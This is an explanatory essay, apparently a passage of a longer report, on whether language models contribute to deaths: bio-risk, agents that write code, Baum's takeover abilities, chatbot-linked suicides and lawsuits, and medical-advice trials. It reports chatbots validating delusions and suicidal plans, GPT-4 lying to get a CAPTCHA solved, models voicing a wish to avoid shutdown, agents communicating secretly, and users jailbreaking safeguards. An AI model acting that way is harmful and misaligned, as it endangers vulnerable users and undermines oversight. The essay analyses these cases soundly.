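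Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* also attributes the danger to models that make planning and troubleshooting easier and cheaper for someone who already means harm. It adds that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself.

Another commenter asked why someone who wanted to end humanity couldn't just get a doctorate in biology and join a virology laboratory. Perhaps a few could, but a doctorate takes years, during which the student may have a change of heart, and very few people seem to have the training, the equipment and the wish to kill everyone. If a language model tutors people well whatever their intentions, it could increase that number, so the third premise fails for attackers.

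### A private answer for each reader

Recombining harmless, publicly available text can also hurt people when nobody intends harm. A leaflet may correctly advise adults to take two tablets every six hours. If a model repeats that advice to a parent asking about a four-year-old, following it could poison the child.

In an interview for the publisher Elsevier, *With the rise of LLMs, what should we really be concerned about?* (Evans, 2023), the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge gives the example of a teenager with symptoms he is too embarrassed to mention to a doctor or to the people looking after him. The teenager asks a language model instead and gets poor advice. Wooldridge says that responsible companies will try to block such questions, but that users can get around the blocks, other companies won't bother, and "people will die as a consequence."

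A medical encyclopaedia contains the information a model needs for its answer, but a teenager using the book has to find the right page and decide whether it applies to him. The model does both for him, and may do both badly. Its mistakes are also harder to catch than those in an encyclopaedia, which any doctor who buys it can check. A mistake in a private chat may appear only once, to a person unlikely to spot it, while the same weakness in the model produces similar mistakes in thousands of other chats.

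Wooldridge accepts nearly all of the pattern-repetition view. He calls ChatGPT a statistical algorithm and says there is absolutely no mind on the other side of the screen. He also thinks the risk of extinction is overstated and ordinary deaths are understated, and he sees no conflict between this and his view that the machine has no mind. Nobody has ever given him a plausible scenario for extinction, and he complains that the subject can "suck all the air out of the room" when people should be discussing harms that are already happening. In a later interview, which Realtid's *Oxfordprofessorn* summarises in Swedish, he still dismisses the idea of robots taking over. He worries instead about the race between technology companies, each of which has to move faster than its rivals without knowing where the race leads.

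His teenager is a prediction rather than a recorded death, and the next section covers whether chatbots have in fact contributed to deaths. The example is still enough to test the argument, because it requires only text, a model that understands nothing and a reader who believes it.

His case against the risk of extinction is weaker. He says that anyone who examines how ChatGPT works can see that it won't crawl out of the computer and take over. That was true of ChatGPT in 2023, but knowing how a model produces text gives us little idea what other people will connect it to.

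### When a computer runs the text

Smith explained in Noahpinion's 2026 post *Updated thoughts on AI risk* why he had become more worried. He still thinks his old post was probably right about the models of early 2023, and says it would have held up if he had written "chatbots" instead of "LLMs". He had treated chatbots as the whole technology and missed that computer code is also a language. He points out that code may even be easier to learn than human language, because a computer can check whether it works.

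The first premise is therefore true but almost useless. A model only outputs text, but some text is code. In a letter, "delete all the records" does nothing until somebody obeys it, while the equivalent line of code deletes the records as soon as a computer runs it. Smith argued that robots don't read prose, but they don't need to, because they run software and models can write software. He also wrote in his 2023 post that language models couldn't deal with a bank unless people built and trained them to do so. That exception undermines his argument, because companies have since built agents, such as OpenAI's dots, that can make payments.

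Smith added starvation as a seventh way people could die once he saw models as writers of code. Nearly all farm machinery in rich countries runs on software, and he expects AI to write all of it soon. If that software stopped working, through sabotage or otherwise, people would begin to starve within weeks, and by then there might not be enough human programmers left to repair it. He cites a trial by Anthropic in which programmers who used AI scored 17% lower than those who didn't on a quiz about ideas they had used minutes earlier. Starvation isn't his main worry, though, because several companies make competing models, and if one went wrong, people could probably use another to repair the software.

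Smith worries most that a terrorist could jailbreak a model, or get around its safeguards, and have it design many lethal viruses and break into automated laboratories to produce them. He says he isn't a biologist and doesn't know whether this is possible. He asked GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, and its answer was that the chance of such a catastrophe is low but not negligible, and that new viruses still need testing in a laboratory.

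The model in Smith's *Here's how we're all going to die* (2026) doesn't need to want anything. The user is an angry sixteen-year-old, and the model does only what he asks. This matters because many people dismiss the danger on the grounds that software has no desires. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to be one of them. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he recalls arguing in early 2025 that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill us. He now counts his old objections among the "layer-1 arguments", the ones that occur to everybody first and already have well-known replies, though he remains very unsure how large the risk is. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written by two sceptics of AI doom forecasts, accepts that software needn't be autonomous or self-aware "to do terrible damage".

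Smith's estimate of the chance that AI causes civilisation to collapse deserves little weight. He raised it about tenfold, to roughly 10%, in Shapira's interview *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* He got there partly by arguing with several chatbots, which started at 1.5% and which he "managed to badger" up to 10%. A chatbot that gives way under pressure may only be sycophantic. He also relied on a 2023 survey of forecasters whose answers clustered around zero and around 10%, and decided that it was safer to act as if the second group were right.

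He is calm about some things that frighten other people. He still thinks it very unlikely that a superintelligent AI would choose to kill us, because it would have little reason to. He ranks an army of killer robots a distant second to a virus, because robots are still crude and an AI would depend on people for physical work for years. He told Shapira that firing every nuclear weapon in the world wouldn't bring down civilisation and would probably kill no more than 150 million people. That estimate depends on there being no nuclear winter, which is disputed.

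### Sarah Constantin and the money

Sarah Constantin, another blogger, also withdrew a reassuring post from 2023, for different reasons. Her "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer" rested mostly on doubt that current methods would ever produce whatever makes human intelligence special. In *Rethinking AI*, she says she no longer stands by that post and now expects the industry to create real minds sooner or later.

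The funding surprised her more than the technology did. Investors including Jeff Bezos, Microsoft and OpenAI put $675 million into a single robot company, Figure AI, when she had assumed that nobody would spend serious money on training robots with AI because chatbots were so much easier to sell. Researchers with unusual ideas about AI also got funding, which she had thought they couldn't. She now thinks that when the prize for building something is huge, difficulty and expense only delay people for a while. This matters for the first premise because a model that only outputs text stays that way only until someone finds it profitable to attach something to it.

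One of Constantin's two remaining doubts counts against Smith's virus. She believes that mastering the physical world takes contact with it, because papers and manuals leave out too much for anyone to invent things that work the first time. She is willing to bet that no drug will reach clinical trials without laboratory tests before the animal tests. If she is right, a virus designed entirely on a computer would probably fail, and an attacker would need a laboratory and many attempts, which would give other people a chance to notice. She also doubts whether current models have agency, by which she means the sort of goal-seeking that animals show, but Smith's story doesn't require this of the model because the angry teenager supplies the goal.

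### Seth Baum's seven characteristics

Baum, who works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, tried to test the most extreme fear more systematically. His article appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2024 and asks whether language models could take over the world and cause a catastrophe. He took a list of the abilities that earlier writers thought an AI would need, mostly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and compared it with published evidence on what the models could do. The list has six abilities and a motive:

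- **Intelligence amplification:** improving its own abilities, for instance by rewriting its code.
- **Strategising:** planning towards distant goals while intelligent opponents try to stop it.
- **Social manipulation:** getting people to help it, knowingly or not.
- **Hacking:** breaking into computer systems for its own purposes.
- **Technology research:** inventing things that give it power over humans.
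- **Economic productivity:** earning money, or running so much of the economy that it no longer needs people.
- **Dangerous goals:** aims that would lead it to take over, with disastrous results.

Baum combines them in a formula, *R* = *P*ₜ × *P*ₖ, where *P*ₜ is the probability that a system could take over and *P*ₖ is the probability of a catastrophe if it could. *P*ₜ depends on the six abilities and *P*ₖ on the system's goals. He doesn't estimate either probability, and he warns that a system might take over without some of these characteristics or fail despite having all of them.

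Baum judged that the models of that time had a low, perhaps very low, chance of being capable of a takeover. They were worst at planning. When researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that still made sense with its words in reverse order, as "Alice likes Bob" does, it offered "We need both to survive", which makes no sense reversed. Models could help human hackers, but Baum saw a large gap between that and running an attack alone. They did better at manipulation. GPT-4 reportedly got a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out robots, by claiming to have poor eyesight.

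Some models had also written that they wanted to avoid being switched off. Baum points out that they might just be reproducing patterns in their training text. That would be reassuring for a chatbot but less so for an agent, because if the agent's text is a command, the computer runs it even if the model was only reproducing a pattern.

However, if models only repeat patterns, they are less likely to take over. A system with no idea of the world outside its text might never try to escape its limits, and it would probably fail if it did. Baum thinks ability and motive go together, so a model that knew enough to take over might well have dangerous goals too. Anyone who is confident that models will never get beyond patterns therefore has a reason to rate the risk of takeover very low, but that doesn't make a model any safer for Wooldridge's teenager.

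Much of Baum's evidence is now out of date. Breakthrough Journal reports that OpenAI's agents broke into outside databases and communicated secretly through message boards during the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, though it sees little sign that they acted of their own volition. Models have also become much better at solving unfamiliar problems. Baum wrote that models doing most of the leading research on language models would be "a much bigger concern". Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence". Coxon's accusation describes what he thinks the companies are aiming at but doesn't show how close they are.

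None of this shows that a takeover is near. CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* argues that some extinction scenarios confuse intelligence with power, since an AI that wanted to cover the planet in paperclip factories would still need planning permission and would face lawsuits and protesters blocking the bulldozers. But Baum recommended watching his list for warning signs and taking stronger measures, such as halting further research, if they appeared. AI has clearly become better at hacking since 2024, so quoting his verdict as reassurance about the agents of late 2026 goes against his own method.

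### The version that survives

A model's text adds hardly any danger if a person reads it before it has any effect, can judge whether it is right, and could have done much the same without it. Much ordinary use meets these conditions, including birthday poems, letters to the council and summaries of reports that the reader has also read.

But these conditions depend on the reader and on what the model is connected to, so showing that the model is a parrot doesn't establish them. A frightened teenager can't judge a diagnosis. An agent's command may run before anyone reads it, and a model that tutors well may help a novice complete work he would have botched alone.

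Smith's original claim also holds if limited to the models he was writing about. The chatbots of early 2023 planned badly, mostly had no tools, and were very unlikely to end the human race.

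## Have conversations with chatbots contributed to deaths?

In December 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out, Gary Marcus forecast that 2023 might bring the first death by chatbot. A case that fits his description came three months later. A Belgian widow gave journalists the record of her husband's six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a chatbot on an app called Chai. The man, in his thirties, had become extremely anxious about climate change. According to press reports, Eliza's messages encouraged his belief that he could give up his life in exchange for AI saving the planet, and included a question about why he hadn't died sooner if he wanted to die and a promise that they would live together in paradise. He killed himself. Chai's founder acknowledged the case and said the company was adding helpful text under conversations on unsafe subjects.

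In many later cases, as in this one, someone already in distress has a long private conversation with a chatbot, which sends replies that no sensible friend would send. Nobody can test what would have happened without the chatbot. Much of what the public knows about these cases comes from lawsuits, where the claims of both the families and the companies are unproven until a court rules.

### Raine, Soelberg and Gavalas

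Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. By November he was telling it about his suicidal thoughts. He died in April 2025, and that August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, using the chat logs as evidence. They allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about methods, helped him draft a suicide note and discouraged him from telling his family how he felt. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages while the company did nothing, and that OpenAI had dropped a safeguard that ended such conversations.

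In its court response that November, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that a full reading of the chats shows it did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Adam had written that he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. OpenAI also argues that he got around the safeguards by pretending to be inventing a character. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company blaming the harm at least partly on his "misuse" of the product.

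Both sides could be describing the same log accurately. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 3,000 messages about Adam's mental health and suicidal thoughts. A hundred referrals in 3,000 messages is about one in thirty, which leaves room for many other kinds of reply. His earlier suicidal thoughts are a good reason to doubt that ChatGPT was the sole cause of his death, but not to doubt that it contributed, because a bad reply is most dangerous to someone who is already thinking about suicide.

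Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Eberson Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025. He believed she was spying on him and had tried to poison him. Soelberg had posted many of his conversations with ChatGPT online, so some of the evidence doesn't depend on a lawsuit. ChatGPT's replies included assurances that he wasn't insane and that his risk of delusion was "near zero". Other replies supported his story about the poisoning and his claim that a receipt from a Chinese restaurant contained symbols connected with his mother and a demon.

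Police reports going back to late 2018, years before ChatGPT existed, describe Soelberg's heavy drinking, suicide threats and suicide attempts. With that history, he might have become paranoid without a chatbot. It is harder to say whether he would have stayed convinced that his mother was his enemy if ChatGPT, which he talked to every day, had challenged that belief.

Adams's estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, and her son's estate sued in a federal one. OpenAI argued that the second suit duplicated the first. Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed in April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused her son's suicide. A court could therefore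 find that the same conversations caused one death but not the other.

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American, killed himself in October 2025 after long conversations with Google's Gemini. His father's lawsuit alleges that the chatbot convinced him that he was on a secret mission to free his sentient AI wife and that federal agents were pursuing him. It also alleges that the conversations led him to attempt a mass-casualty attack near Miami International Airport. Google responded that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times. OpenAI offered much the same defence in the Raine case.

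If the allegations are true, the problem isn't peculiar to one company's product. The alleged attack, had it succeeded, would also have killed people who had never opened the app. (Relatives have sued over medication advice and over shootings by people who consulted ChatGPT as well. Later sections deal with those.)

### How a conversation could make someone worse

"AI psychosis" is a provisional name for delusions that appear or get worse during sustained chatbot use. It isn't a diagnosis, and most accounts describe delusions without the hallucinations and disordered thinking that often accompany psychotic illness. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way it could develop. The rough sequence below combines that proposal with other researchers' writing on memory and long conversations.

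1. Someone uses a chatbot for work or homework, finds it helpful and comes to trust it.
2. The conversation turns to personal or philosophical matters. The person may be lonely or under stress, and the chatbot is awake at three in the morning. Without fear of being judged, they mention ideas they wouldn't tell a colleague.
3. The chatbot, being sycophantic, agrees. It may also invent facts that support the idea.
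4. If the product has memory across chats, it can bring the idea back the next day, so that opening a new conversation no longer means starting afresh.
5. The conversation grows very long, and safeguards that worked in the first few messages work less well.
6. The person becomes surer and writes with more conviction, and the chatbot returns that conviction with details added. Meanwhile the person sleeps less and sees fewer people who might disagree.

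A man in Ontario with no previous psychiatric diagnosis asked ChatGPT for help with his son's assignment. Over the next three weeks he became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula, and he stopped eating and sleeping properly. A case report from the United States describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. Her chat log shows that the chatbot encouraged the belief and reassured her that she wasn't crazy. She was also short of sleep and taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

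Olisaeloka and colleagues think it equally plausible that the illness comes first. A person who is becoming manic often sleeps little and talks a lot, and a chatbot is available all night, when few people are. The chat log would then contain a burst of heavy use just before the crisis even if the chatbot had done nothing to cause it. Early symptoms can also lead to heavy use that then makes the symptoms worse.

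### Testing the links

Researchers can't ethically try to drive volunteers into psychosis, so they test parts of the sequence separately. There is good evidence that chatbots are sycophantic. In experiments that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026, leading models validated users about 50% more than other humans did, including in potentially harmful situations, according to Olisaeloka and colleagues. Cheng's team also found that sycophantic replies made people less inclined to act considerately towards others and more dependent on the AI. These results support the early steps of the sequence but don't show whether the later ones follow, because a person can become slightly more self-righteous and attached to a chatbot without becoming close to delusional.

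There is also evidence that safeguards weaken in long conversations, some of it from OpenAI, which has acknowledged the problem. In October 2025 the company published results from a test of conversations about suicide and self-harm that ran to 40 turns. With the August version of GPT-5, the share of good replies fell as the conversation got longer. The October version stayed more stable, so engineers were able to reduce the problem, at least on the company's own test.

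Forty turns is long for a test. Many methods use five, whereas the harmful conversations clinicians describe often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, as Morrin and colleagues point out. Psychosis-bench, a benchmark with 12-turn scenarios, scores every reply instead of only the last, so researchers can see when a model starts to go wrong. A reply gets 0 if it brings the user back to reality, 1 if it goes along with the delusion and 2 if it amplifies it.

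Nicholls and colleagues (2026) examined how earlier conversation shapes a model's response to delusional beliefs, and Moore and colleagues (2026) built DelusionEval, which measures chatbot behaviour linked to delusions. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) cites both when it suggests that risk builds up over long use partly because safety deteriorates.

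A chatbot can also fail someone at risk of suicide by disengaging. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, had 43 therapists and trainees play clients in conversation with OLMo-2-32b, an open model. Each client revealed seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness or an earlier attempt, one per message. The therapists marked 829 replies for qualities such as empathy, naming the danger and inviting the client to keep talking. As clients revealed more risk factors, the model became less likely to invite them to continue.

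Good clinical practice is the opposite. Judd and colleagues cite research showing that asking people about suicide doesn't plant the idea and may reduce it. Each message in their experiment added both length and a new risk factor, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. They also tested only one model, and not one that many people use for support. Still, the result raises a problem for proposals to have chatbots refuse to discuss suicide. An abrupt refusal may stop a chatbot from encouraging someone, but it may also leave that person alone with the thought.

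All of these mental-health tests grade what the model writes. In *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), one model plays 100 invented people with different levels of suicide risk while another grades the chatbot's replies. The grader agrees with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another, so this is a reasonable test of replies, but because the people are invented, it can't measure whether the replies affect recovery or deaths. Real people's states of mind are also hard to judge from a transcript, since two people can type the same sentence in very different states.

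### What 185 reports can tell us

The Human Line Project, a support group in Montreal, has a web form where people can report that a chatbot harmed someone's mental health. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, most of them at King's College London, analysed the responses from August 2025 to early February 2026. After they removed duplicates and responses with too little detail, 185 reports remained, 95 from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others.

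Pairs of clinicians read each report and judged that 102 described delusions. These were more often grandiose than persecutory, and the most common theme was that the AI was conscious. In 50 of these reports, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Social isolation came up in 57% of all the reports, a relationship breakdown in a third and job loss in about a sixth. Eleven reports mentioned suicidal thoughts, and four, all from people close to the user, described a death by suicide.

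These reports don't show how common such harm is. People who had used a chatbot without trouble had no reason to fill in the form, and nobody knows how many users the 185 represent. A claim that 2% of cases ended in suicide would be meaningless for the same reason. The reports also can't establish cause, because there is no comparison group of similar people who didn't use chatbots, and the researchers couldn't verify the accounts or the diagnoses. The researchers acknowledge these limits and call their findings a preliminary signal.

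There are also other reasons to be cautious about these reports. Isolation was 54 percentage points more common in the reports from relatives and friends than in those from users. People with delusions may not notice that they have withdrawn, but the form for relatives also asked directly about isolation and about whether the person thought the AI was alive, and direct questions tend to produce more reports of what they ask about. Before the raters discussed their disagreements, their judgments of whether delusions were present matched for only 71% of the reports.

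In most of the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI released its overly flattering GPT-4o update and extended ChatGPT's memory across chats. The timing fits the proposed mechanism, but use was also growing quickly. And because the reporting form opened in August 2025, it would mostly have attracted people with recent experiences regardless of what happened in April.

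Health records avoid some of these problems because patients don't choose to be in the sample. Olisaeloka and colleagues report that a Danish team searched the clinical notes of a large psychiatric service and found 38 patients whose use of chatbots appeared to have had harmful consequences, most often delusions, suicidality or self-harm. Clinicians saw these patients in person, so the cases are better evidence than anonymous web reports. But the search could find only what clinicians thought to ask about and write down, and a count of harmed patients doesn't show whether chatbot users fare worse than other patients.

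A cohort study would follow users and similar non-users and compare how many become ill or die. Morrin and colleagues want to measure how common suspected cases are rather than rely on anecdotes. In *It Is the Journey*, they call for clinicians to collect reports of these cases, ask patients to donate their transcripts, and link both to records of hospital admissions and self-harm.

### Over 100,000 suicides a year with no effect at all

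Even a perfect list of cases would leave out the number of deaths to expect anyway. About 746,000 people killed themselves worldwide in 2021, according to an estimate that Belli and colleagues cite. That is a little over 9 in every 100,000 people. Suppose ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users die by suicide at a rate of 9 per 100,000 a year:

1,200,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000

So if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, about 108,000 of its users would still kill themselves every year, or nearly 300 a day. If it raised or lowered that rate by 1%, there would be about 1,080 more or fewer deaths a year.

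The calculation assumes that users are as likely to die by suicide as the average person in the world, that the number of users stays the same all year, and that the 1% is an average over all users. None of these assumptions is exactly right. The United States had more than 48,000 suicides in 2024, a rate of about 14 per 100,000, and at that rate the total among users would be 168,000. Users may also be younger, richer or lonelier than other people. Changing the assumptions shifts the total by tens of thousands, but a 1% change would still involve many lives, though only a small fraction of the deaths.

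If a tenth of the 108,000 had told ChatGPT about their troubles, 10,800 families a year could find such a conversation on a phone, even if it had made no difference to the outcome. A list of several dozen deaths is therefore compatible with a chatbot that causes a thousand deaths a year, one that prevents a thousand, or one that causes three thousand and prevents four thousand. The list is also lopsided, because people who felt calmer after a conversation don't end up in news stories or lawsuits.

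The logs are a separate kind of evidence. A chatbot that endorses a man's belief that his mother is poisoning him has plainly done something dangerous, and we can see that without a death rate. We need the rate to work out whether chatbot conversations overall cause more deaths than they prevent.

Measuring it would take a very large study. For two equally large groups that differ only in chatbot use, the number of deaths needed in each is roughly 15.7 ÷ (ln *r*)², where *r* is the ratio of their suicide rates. (This uses the usual standards: an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm.)

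| Change in the suicide rate | Deaths needed in each group | People in each group, followed for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 33 | 360,000 |
| 20% increase | 470 | 5.2 million |
| 10% increase | 1,700 | 19 million |
| 1% increase | 158,000 | 1.8 billion |

A country with good health records could detect a doubling if researchers knew who used chatbots and could account for the possibility that unhappy people use them more. Several countries together might detect a 20% increase. No study of this kind could detect a 1% increase, because each group compared would need more people than use ChatGPT.

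### People who ask a chatbot for help

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was 1.2 million people a week, a figure Belli and colleagues still use in 2026. If the share is the same today, the number is about 1.8 million.

At 108,000 suicides a year, about 2,100 users die by suicide each week, so even if all of them had shown signs in conversation, well over 99% of the 1.8 million would survive the week. Clinicians also have difficulty predicting who will die. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) quotes Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who said that only three or four in a hundred people at high risk kill themselves over the next couple of years. Because a company can't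 pick out the people who will die, it can only decide how its software replies to everyone who shows signs of risk.

Small differences in those replies could matter a great deal. At 1.8 million people a week, there are about 94 million cases a year, counting each person once for every week they show these signs. If the reply decided whether the person lived or died in one of every 100,000 cases, more than 900 lives a year would be saved or lost.

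There are good reasons to think that chatbots also save some lives. Therapy is expensive and often unavailable, and some people avoid crisis lines because they fear that the police will come or a hospital will hold them against their will. A chatbot is free and available at any hour, and people say they can confide in it without embarrassment. Up to one in eight American adolescents already use chatbots for mental health support. Saltz and Leibowicz report a suggestion that chatbots could act as "gatekeepers", the term suicide-prevention trainers use for ordinary people who know how to ask about suicide, persuade someone to accept help and refer them to it.

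Researchers at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, in a randomised trial. In 2025 they reported that its users' depression had eased more than that of people on a waiting list. Therabot is a specialised product, a waiting list is a weak comparison, and the trial was far too small to detect any effect on deaths. It does show that a conversation with a language model can leave a depressed person better off, which should not surprise anyone who accepts that chatbots might do harm through what they say.

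We don't know whether chatbots have raised or lowered the number of suicides. Judging from the published Soelberg conversations, it seems likely that they have contributed to some deaths. With hundreds of millions of users, they have probably also helped some people stay alive. The people they harm may differ from the people they help. A warm and agreeable listener might benefit a lonely person with depression but could be disastrous for somebody with paranoid beliefs.

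### Where the lawsuits stand

In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court ordered twelve lawsuits against OpenAI to proceed together as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The order put one judge in charge of the preliminary work for all twelve, but did not decide who is right. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the motion that led to the order describes eight of the cases, and five of those are over deaths. The people who died were aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

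Much of the legal argument so far concerns whether a chatbot is a product or a service. Product liability law covers only products, and OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). AI companies may also invoke the constitutional right to free speech and Section 230, a law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The article gives a reason to doubt that Section 230 will help them: the families are challenging specific design features, which they argue the law doesn't protect.

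Lawyers look to *Garcia v. Character Technologies* for guidance. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI app after her fourteen-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge let the case go ahead and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. According to National Law Review, the ruling treated the chatbot as a product, at least for claims about its design, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The parties then settled, so the court never decided whether the chatbot contributed to the boy's death.

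If one of the California death cases reaches a jury, the family will generally have to prove negligence by showing that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the death. They won't have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause. OpenAI's evidence about Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts will matter to that judgement but won't necessarily settle it.

State governments have taken a different approach, suing OpenAI mainly for deception. The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued on 14 October 2026, and Florida had done so in June. They accuse the company of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they weren't (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A deception case depends largely on what the company said and knew, so the states may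 be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Also on 14 October, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more private suits, including one over the death of a fifteen-year-old, Mathias Habib.

Many of the California cases concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, as IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026) notes. OpenAI says its newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help. A verdict in the GPT-4o cases could still decide what companies owe to the users of later models.

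The most recent ruling, on 3 December, came in the lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT sealed, except for one name and passages that explain how to make weapons, and set their release for 8 December, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). The documents to be released are the plaintiffs' complaints with most of the redactions removed, so the public will read the passages the plaintiffs' lawyers selected, not necessarily the whole log.

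## When does false information from a model cost lives?

People were dying from false information long before they could get it from a chatbot. In early 2020, a rumour spread in Iran that drinking alcohol could prevent or cure COVID-19. Iran bans alcohol, so drinkers buy it from bootleggers, who sometimes sell methanol, an industrial alcohol that can blind or kill. In *Double trouble*, Hassanian-Moghaddam, Zamani and colleagues (2020) counted 5,876 hospital admissions and 800 registered deaths from methanol poisoning in ten weeks. In *COVID-19 and Alcohol Poisoning*, Heidari and Sayfouri (2021) name the belief that alcohol could destroy the virus inside the body as a major cause.

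Most of the 800 people who died had probably never acted on the rumour. In *A cross-sectional multicenter linkage study of hospital admissions and mortality*, Mahdavi, Zamani and colleagues (2022) recorded why 795 poisoned adults had been drinking. Of these, 653 drank for recreation, and only 25, about 3%, swallowed hand sanitiser to prevent or cure COVID-19. If the same share applied to the 800 deaths, about 25 people died because they believed the rumour. The true figure could be higher, because the hospitals covered only 11 of Iran's 31 provinces. But Iran punishes drinking, so patients had more reason to invent a medical excuse than to hide one.

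The rumour may also have killed people who didn't believe it. According to local news cited by Hassanian-Moghaddam and colleagues, demand for alcohol rose so much that bootleggers bleached industrial alcohol to disguise it and sold it as the drinkable kind, which could kill someone who only wanted a bottle for a party. But some of the demand came from people following good advice to disinfect their hands, and Iran had methanol outbreaks before the pandemic, including one in 2018 that poisoned 768 people and killed 96. The rumour could have caused anywhere from a few dozen deaths to several hundred.

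False hopes about medicines did damage too. In March 2020 Donald Trump called hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, a "game changer". News reports from several countries then described people dosing themselves with it, including some overdoses and deaths, according to *Event-Based Surveillance of Poisonings and Potentially Hazardous Exposures*, a review of the pandemic's first year. Another drug, ivermectin, had stopped the virus in a laboratory dish, and many people took that to mean it worked in patients. Health authorities across Latin America put it in their treatment guidelines. Researchers in Peru then struggled to find volunteers who weren't already taking it, which hindered the trials that could test whether it worked.

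A language model can give someone bad advice, which can kill directly if that person follows it. It can also produce false content that reaches many people, usually causing harm indirectly by affecting public opinion, governments and health services. To judge the first danger, we need to know what people do with a model's advice, and to judge the second, how persuasive the false content is and how many people see it.

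### The Oxford trial

In February 2026 Andrew Bean and colleagues published a randomised trial of medical advice from chatbots in *Nature Medicine*. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) calls it the largest user study of its kind. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. The researchers gave these scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain, who had to work out what was wrong and what to do, such as seeing a GP or calling an ambulance. Some used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly Google.

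The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, without going through a member of the public. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the results.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as the people with chatbots. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024), since updated to cover the trial, reports that the control group was better at identifying the condition.

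Much of the models' knowledge didn't reach the users. About half the mistakes seemed to come from users leaving out important details, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour but not how often they came or exactly where they were. The model suggested indigestion, but the correct answer was gallstones. A doctor would have asked for the missing details. Other users got a mixture of good and bad suggestions and couldn't tell which was which.

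Small changes in wording also mattered. Two participants described the same brain haemorrhage, with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The one who wrote "worst headache ever" got the correct advice to go to hospital. The other wrote that the headache was "terrible", and the model recommended lying down in a dark room. A real patient who followed that advice might have died.

Even so, the two groups in the trial chose the right action about equally often, so it doesn't show that chatbots make people's decisions more dangerous overall. The models may have helped some participants and misled others. The scoring also counts sending someone with a cold to hospital as a mistake, though this is unlikely to kill anyone. The trial does show that a model which passes medical exams won't necessarily be as good at helping a frightened member of the public.

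Nobody in the trial was ill, and people may describe their own pain more carefully than invented pain. The models were also old by the time the results came out. OpenAI told the New York Times, in a report carried by CNA, that it had retired the version in the trial and that its current models were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. If the company's own figure is right, this change addresses the trial's main problem.

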